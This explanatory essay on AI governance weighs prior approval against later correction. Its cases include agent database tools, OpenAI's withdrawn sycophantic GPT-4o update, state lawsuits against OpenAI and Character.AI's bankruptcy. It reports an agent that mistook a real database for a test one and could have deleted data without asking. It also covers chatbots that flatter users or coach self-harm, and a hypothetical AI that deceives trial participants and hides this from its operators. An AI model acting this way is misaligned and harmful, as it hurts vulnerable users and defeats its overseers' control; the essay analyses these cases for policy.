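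Waghmare and Sufi's classes aren't a reliable standard either. They call the classes drafts, and AI helped write them. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools, also with AI help, he agreed with the draft class for only 75 and chose a more cautious one for 67. The sample probably contained more difficult cases than usual, because it included every tool from the two classes between "no effect" and "hard to recover", but even people who designed the classes can evidently disagree about them.

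A tool's name may not show everything the tool can do. The AI assistant suggested that a tool for searching a web page had no effect, overlooking an option to save the results to a file. A database command that begins with "SELECT" normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes them. Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore checks the details of each command as well as the tool's name, and treats any tool it doesn't recognise as irreversible. This produces some needless requests, but each takes about a minute of someone's time, while wrongly treating a command as reversible could lead to the loss of a database.

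*POLAR* describes another approach, in which software looks for a series of actions that would restore the starting state and rejects the agent's plan if it can't find a good enough one. With this approach, tools don't need fixed labels. But the tested version doesn't simulate everything an action would change, so it could miss a side effect.

Letting the agent classify which actions are irreversible is the riskiest choice, because the misunderstanding that causes a harmful action can also make that action look safe. In July, Claude Opus 5 mistook another database for a test database. Even with a rule requiring it to ask before irreversible deletions, it might well have gone ahead without asking, because the rule wouldn't have seemed to apply to a test database. A password that opened only the test database would have stopped it despite this mistake.

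Correction can therefore replace prior approval for much of an agent's routine work on files and databases, if the agent can't reach the backups and someone checks the results soon afterwards. It can't replace approval for messages to outsiders, disclosures of data or irreversible payments. For these actions, a company should withhold access from agents that don't need it and require the others to get a person's approval first.

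## Can dangerous advice or instructions be corrected after they are given?

A woman who finds a fake nude of herself has a reason to report it, but people who receive dangerous advice from a chatbot often don't. A user in a suicidal crisis may feel understood when the chatbot agrees that things are hopeless. A man who gets help planning an attack has even less reason to complain, because the chatbot did what he wanted. Usually nobody else sees either conversation, so almost none of these answers are caught, and someone may have died by the time anyone else finds out.

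### The flattering update to ChatGPT

A company can sometimes find a fault like this without waiting for victims to complain. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

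OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday could see clearly that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The fault probably came from training. OpenAI rewards a model for better answers, and this update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like to hear that they are right, so the new reward seems to have weakened the main one, which had limited flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier OpenAI statement, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

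The tests before release had mostly gone well, and a small group of trial users liked the update. None of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had instructed its models to avoid it in its own specification, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025). The safety tests that could block a release mainly checked whether the model would help malicious users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the trial users liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

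Withdrawing the update protected people who would have used it later. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year, or about one every ten weeks. Assuming the flattering version would otherwise have lasted ten weeks and done the same harm every day, withdrawing it after five days prevented about 93% of the harm. The withdrawal did not prevent any harm to someone who acted on its encouragement that Saturday. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so if the update seriously harmed one user in a million, it harmed about 500 people.

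The withdrawal also left the bad advice in old conversations. If a user reopened one, the restored model might treat that advice as part of the discussion. OpenAI could have searched its records for people who seemed to be in crisis that weekend and sent them a message offering help. This would have reached people who would never complain, and it could have come in time for some of them, because a crisis can last for weeks. But the company would have had to search very private conversations.

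OpenAI probably noticed the fault quickly because it affected ordinary conversations with millions of people. A fault that appears only when a user is in crisis would hardly change the overall feedback, and some of the users it harmed might give the response a thumbs-up.

### What families and states allege

Megan Garcia of Florida sued the chatbot company Character.AI, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She said his death resulted from long and intimate conversations with the company's AI characters. According to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), the parties settled, and many similar lawsuits followed.

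In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also sued the company's CEO, Sam Altman. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists claims of negligence and strict liability, under which a company can owe damages even if it was careful. The complaint describes the death of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16 after extensive conversations with ChatGPT. It also alleges that the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University used the chatbot.

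Florida's complaint cites OpenAI's admission about the flattering update, according to PPC Land. The admission is fair evidence, but using it this way could make companies less willing to explain their mistakes in public, and other developers would then learn less from those mistakes.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. According to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others. Arizona alleges that the chatbot sometimes discourages teenagers from telling parents, friends or the authorities what they have told it. If that is true, the fault that harms a teenager also makes it less likely that anyone will find out and complain.

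The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and award penalties and damages (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). They are suing under consumer protection laws, which let an attorney general act without waiting for each victim to come forward. This partly makes up for the lack of complaints, although Florida still built much of its case on people who had already died.

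OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. In August, it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company also said teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. This average isn't very reassuring, because it can hide a few very heavy users. If 99 teenagers spend ten minutes each and one spends eight hours, the average is still under 15 minutes.

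No court has decided whether the states are right. But nearly all the measures OpenAI lists in its defence are preventive, such as parental controls, break reminders and software that estimates a user's age. The company acknowledged in its reply to Florida that this work "will not bring a child back", as quoted in Sky News' *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI* (2026).

### Will Character.AI's victims be paid?

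Money is the main remedy left for a bereaved family, but the company may not have enough. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It blamed high costs and possible liabilities from lawsuits and dealings with regulators, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). In August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

The winning bid for the platform was worth more than $32 million, and Disney agreed to pay another $20 million for a licence and certain other assets, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that only $24.7 million of the platform bid is cash. If the court approves both sales at a hearing due on 7 and 8 December, they will bring in about $45 million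 in cash, roughly what the company was losing every five months.

In an American bankruptcy, secured lenders and the costs of the case are usually paid before people with ordinary claims, such as bereaved families. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these take $15 million of the $45 million and that ordinary claims total $300 million. The remaining $30 million would cover ten cents on the dollar, so a family owed $5 million would receive $500,000.

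The families probably can't recover the rest from the buyer. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says Character.AI wants to sell its assets free of all claims. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a contract signed in November also required the court to find that the buyer isn't liable for users' earlier conversations with the chatbots. The price has since risen from $10 million, and other final terms may differ too.

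Little is public about who the claimants are or what they will get. Character.AI listed more than 200 parties to notify, but that list can include suppliers and other businesses as well as injured users. In mid-October, the filings Bot Mutiny reviewed didn't explain how the lawsuits would be treated, and ordinary creditors had no official committee to represent them.

Some claimants may be able to sue people or companies richer than the company that ran the chatbot. Garcia also sued Google, which had made a $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI in 2024 and hired its founders. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names the founders personally as defendants. But claimants must prove that these defendants were themselves responsible, which may be harder than proving a case against the chatbot company.

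Character.AI is close to what Shavell would call judgment-proof, since it may owe more than it can pay. It had always struggled to make a profit, so its bankruptcy doesn't prove that lawsuits destroyed it. The cause hardly matters to the families, because a young AI company can fail for ordinary business reasons before it pays for the harm it did.

The sale could also make it harder to fix the chatbot. Rijo found that the November contract didn't bind the buyer to any privacy or safety rules after the sale, although Character.AI said in its announcement that the buyer is committed to high standards. The accounts of users under 18 won't transfer, which protects their privacy. But families who still want to sue will need someone to keep the conversations in those accounts, because they may be the best evidence of what the chatbot wrote.

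### Knowledge and models that nobody can recall

If a chatbot helps someone make progress towards a weapon, deleting the conversation doesn't make them forget what they learned, and the developer can't find copies they have saved or sent to others. The developer can correct the model so that the next person doesn't get the same help, but one person may be enough to cause a disaster.

Late discovery can still help. Preparing a serious attack may take months, and a company that finds the conversation in its records in that time can close the account and alert the police. This could stop the attack, but only if someone searches the records and recognises the danger, because the user won't report himself and his intended victims don't know about him.

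The case for prevention is also weaker when the information is easy to find elsewhere. Refusing to repeat what is in a school textbook protects almost nobody. Prevention matters most for help that a person couldn't otherwise get, such as having an expert patiently correct their mistakes.

Developers therefore apply most of their controls for these risks before the model answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that it tests its most advanced models before release to see whether they can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It also has people inside and outside the company attack a model's safeguards to find weaknesses. Anthropic relies on the refusals and filters described earlier. A scientist who is wrongly blocked by them can still ask a colleague.

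None of this protects a model once its developer has published its *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model answers. Anyone who downloads them can run the model privately and retrain it to remove its refusals. As Roetzer told the Marketing AI Institute, nobody can roll back an open-source model the way OpenAI rolled back its flattering update.

Publishing a corrected version helps only people who want it. Suppose 100,000 people have downloaded a model that turns out to give dangerous help, and 99.9% of them switch to a safer version. The 100 who keep the old version include anyone who downloaded it for that help. So before release, the developer has to test the weights with the refusals removed, as an attacker would use them, and leave dangerous material out of the training data where possible.

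### Making companies pay for near misses

If prevention fails and a million people die, no lawsuit can make the developer pay the full cost. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes making companies pay earlier, when a smaller accident shows that they risked a catastrophe. Courts would add *punitive damages*, a payment beyond the victim's loss, to account for the catastrophe that could have happened.

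Weil imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its operators. One hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. A jury decides that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected cost of $2 billion. Dividing that among the participants, each would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000. A developer that expected such awards would have a reason to prevent catastrophes as well as ordinary accidents.

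American law would have to change first. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they dislike awards many times larger than the victim's loss. In Weil's example, the punitive damages are 200 times the loss. He argues that state courts could change the rules, but he would prefer legislation because developers need to know what they might owe before they build a system.

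Another problem is that the jury has to estimate the risk. If it put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the punitive damages would fall from $2 billion to $200 million, and nobody has a reliable way to choose between the two estimates. Weil replies that regulators also have to estimate the danger when they decide how strict to be, and that they have to do it before anything has gone wrong, without a jury's knowledge of how the system failed.

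Weil is responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate advanced AI. They worry that the law changes too slowly, that strict liability could hold back useful products, and that some developers will take irrational risks whatever the legal consequences. Weil thinks strict liability would discourage a product only if its risks exceeded its benefits, and that governments can subsidise AI work that benefits everyone. He adds that strict liability gives developers a reason to invent new safety methods, while negligence law requires only established ones.

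Weil's proposal depends most on near misses being common. Suppose only one in ten systems with this level of risk causes an accident that leads to a lawsuit. A developer would then expect to pay $200 million per system for a risk valued at $2 billion. To make up the difference, the court would have to award $20 billion in each lawsuit, which could bankrupt the developer. Weil accepts that his approach works badly if near misses are unlikely, or if the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents do little to prevent catastrophes.

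Chatbot help with a weapon is a difficult case for Weil because a near miss may have no victim. If the police arrest a man before he hurts anyone, nobody has an injury to sue over, even though the chatbot's failure was just as serious. Weil thinks governments may need to regulate open-source releases directly, since the developer can't be held responsible for everything that follows from them.

### Insurers as inspectors

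Punitive damages also don't deter a company that can't pay them. An award of $2 billion would be more than 40 times the cash from Character.AI's sales. Weil therefore wants governments to require liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could release a system only if an insurer agreed to cover it or investors provided enough money to cover it without one. In practice, the insurer would be doing preventive oversight, and Weil admits that his proposal combines liability with advance regulation.

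Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, prefers a narrower requirement that covers catastrophes but not routine losses. He wants it to encourage a single specialised insurer for the few largest developers, ideally a *mutual*, which its customers own. Each developer would help to pay for the others' disasters, so it would have a reason to insist that they be careful. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement just by setting up its own insurer, because the developer would still bear the risk.

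Insurers can charge risky customers more, refuse to cover them, inspect their work and pay for safety research. But Trout also describes cases in which insurers underpriced coverage to win customers, or encouraged firms to fill in checklists and hide information instead of becoming safer. A single insurer would have no competitors to undercut, but it could become complacent, and developers that owned it might prefer low premiums to strict inspections.

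An insurer can't pay for a $1 trillion catastrophe either. If it can lose at most $20 billion, it has little financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $20 billion or $1 trillion. Weil's punitive damages would help by making the insurer pay for near misses, in amounts it could afford but would want to avoid. The insurance requirement could also amount to a ban if insurers refused to offer cover, as some have tried to do for AI. That may be the right result for a very dangerous model, but an insurer might also refuse to cover a fairly safe one just because it has no past losses to base a price on.

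### Learning from small failures

The best argument for accepting some failures is that people use AI in ways that developers don't foresee. OpenAI says it tests for known severe risks before release, but real use helps it find subtler problems. It hadn't paid much attention to how many people asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice until after the update that made the model flatter users. It then added tests for sycophancy and promised to let bad behaviour block a release even when users liked the model. If it keeps that promise, what it learned from a few days of failure in 2025 will protect many later users.

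Gradual release, as in the limited trials that Guerreiro and colleagues propose, should reduce the harm done before such faults are found. But OpenAI's small trial of the update measured whether people liked the answers, which is a poor test for flattery because people like being flattered. A useful trial has to measure harm separately, for instance by having clinicians review a sample of conversations with users who seem distressed.

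Small trials also miss rare harms. If a model seriously harms one user in 100,000, a trial with 10,000 users has about a 90% chance of harming nobody. A release to 500 million users would harm about 5,000. OpenAI plans to let volunteers try some updates early, but volunteers may be less vulnerable than the people who most need protection.

Developers can learn from failures after release if the early ones are mild, have the same causes as the severe ones and are noticed in time. They must also be able to withdraw the model, which they can't do once its weights are published. Problems with a chatbot's everyday tone meet these conditions fairly well, but encouragement of self-harm doesn't, because the first failure may result in a death. Developers should therefore test for such encouragement in long conversations before release, and keep checking afterwards for signs that users are in crisis.

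Correction after the fact suits help with weapons even less. A trial with vetted biologists can show which legitimate questions a filter blocks, but it is unlikely to include an attacker. Weil also warns that a system with harmful goals might hide them until it could do more damage, leaving no small failures to learn from. Developers can learn more safely from testers who deliberately try to misuse the model than from real criminals.

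Anthropic took the safer approach with Fable 5's biology filter by starting strict and loosening it later. The strict filter mistakenly blocked some useful answers for students and scientists, but Anthropic could restore them once it had a better filter. If it had started with a loose filter and tightened it after someone misused the model, it couldn't have taken back the help already given.
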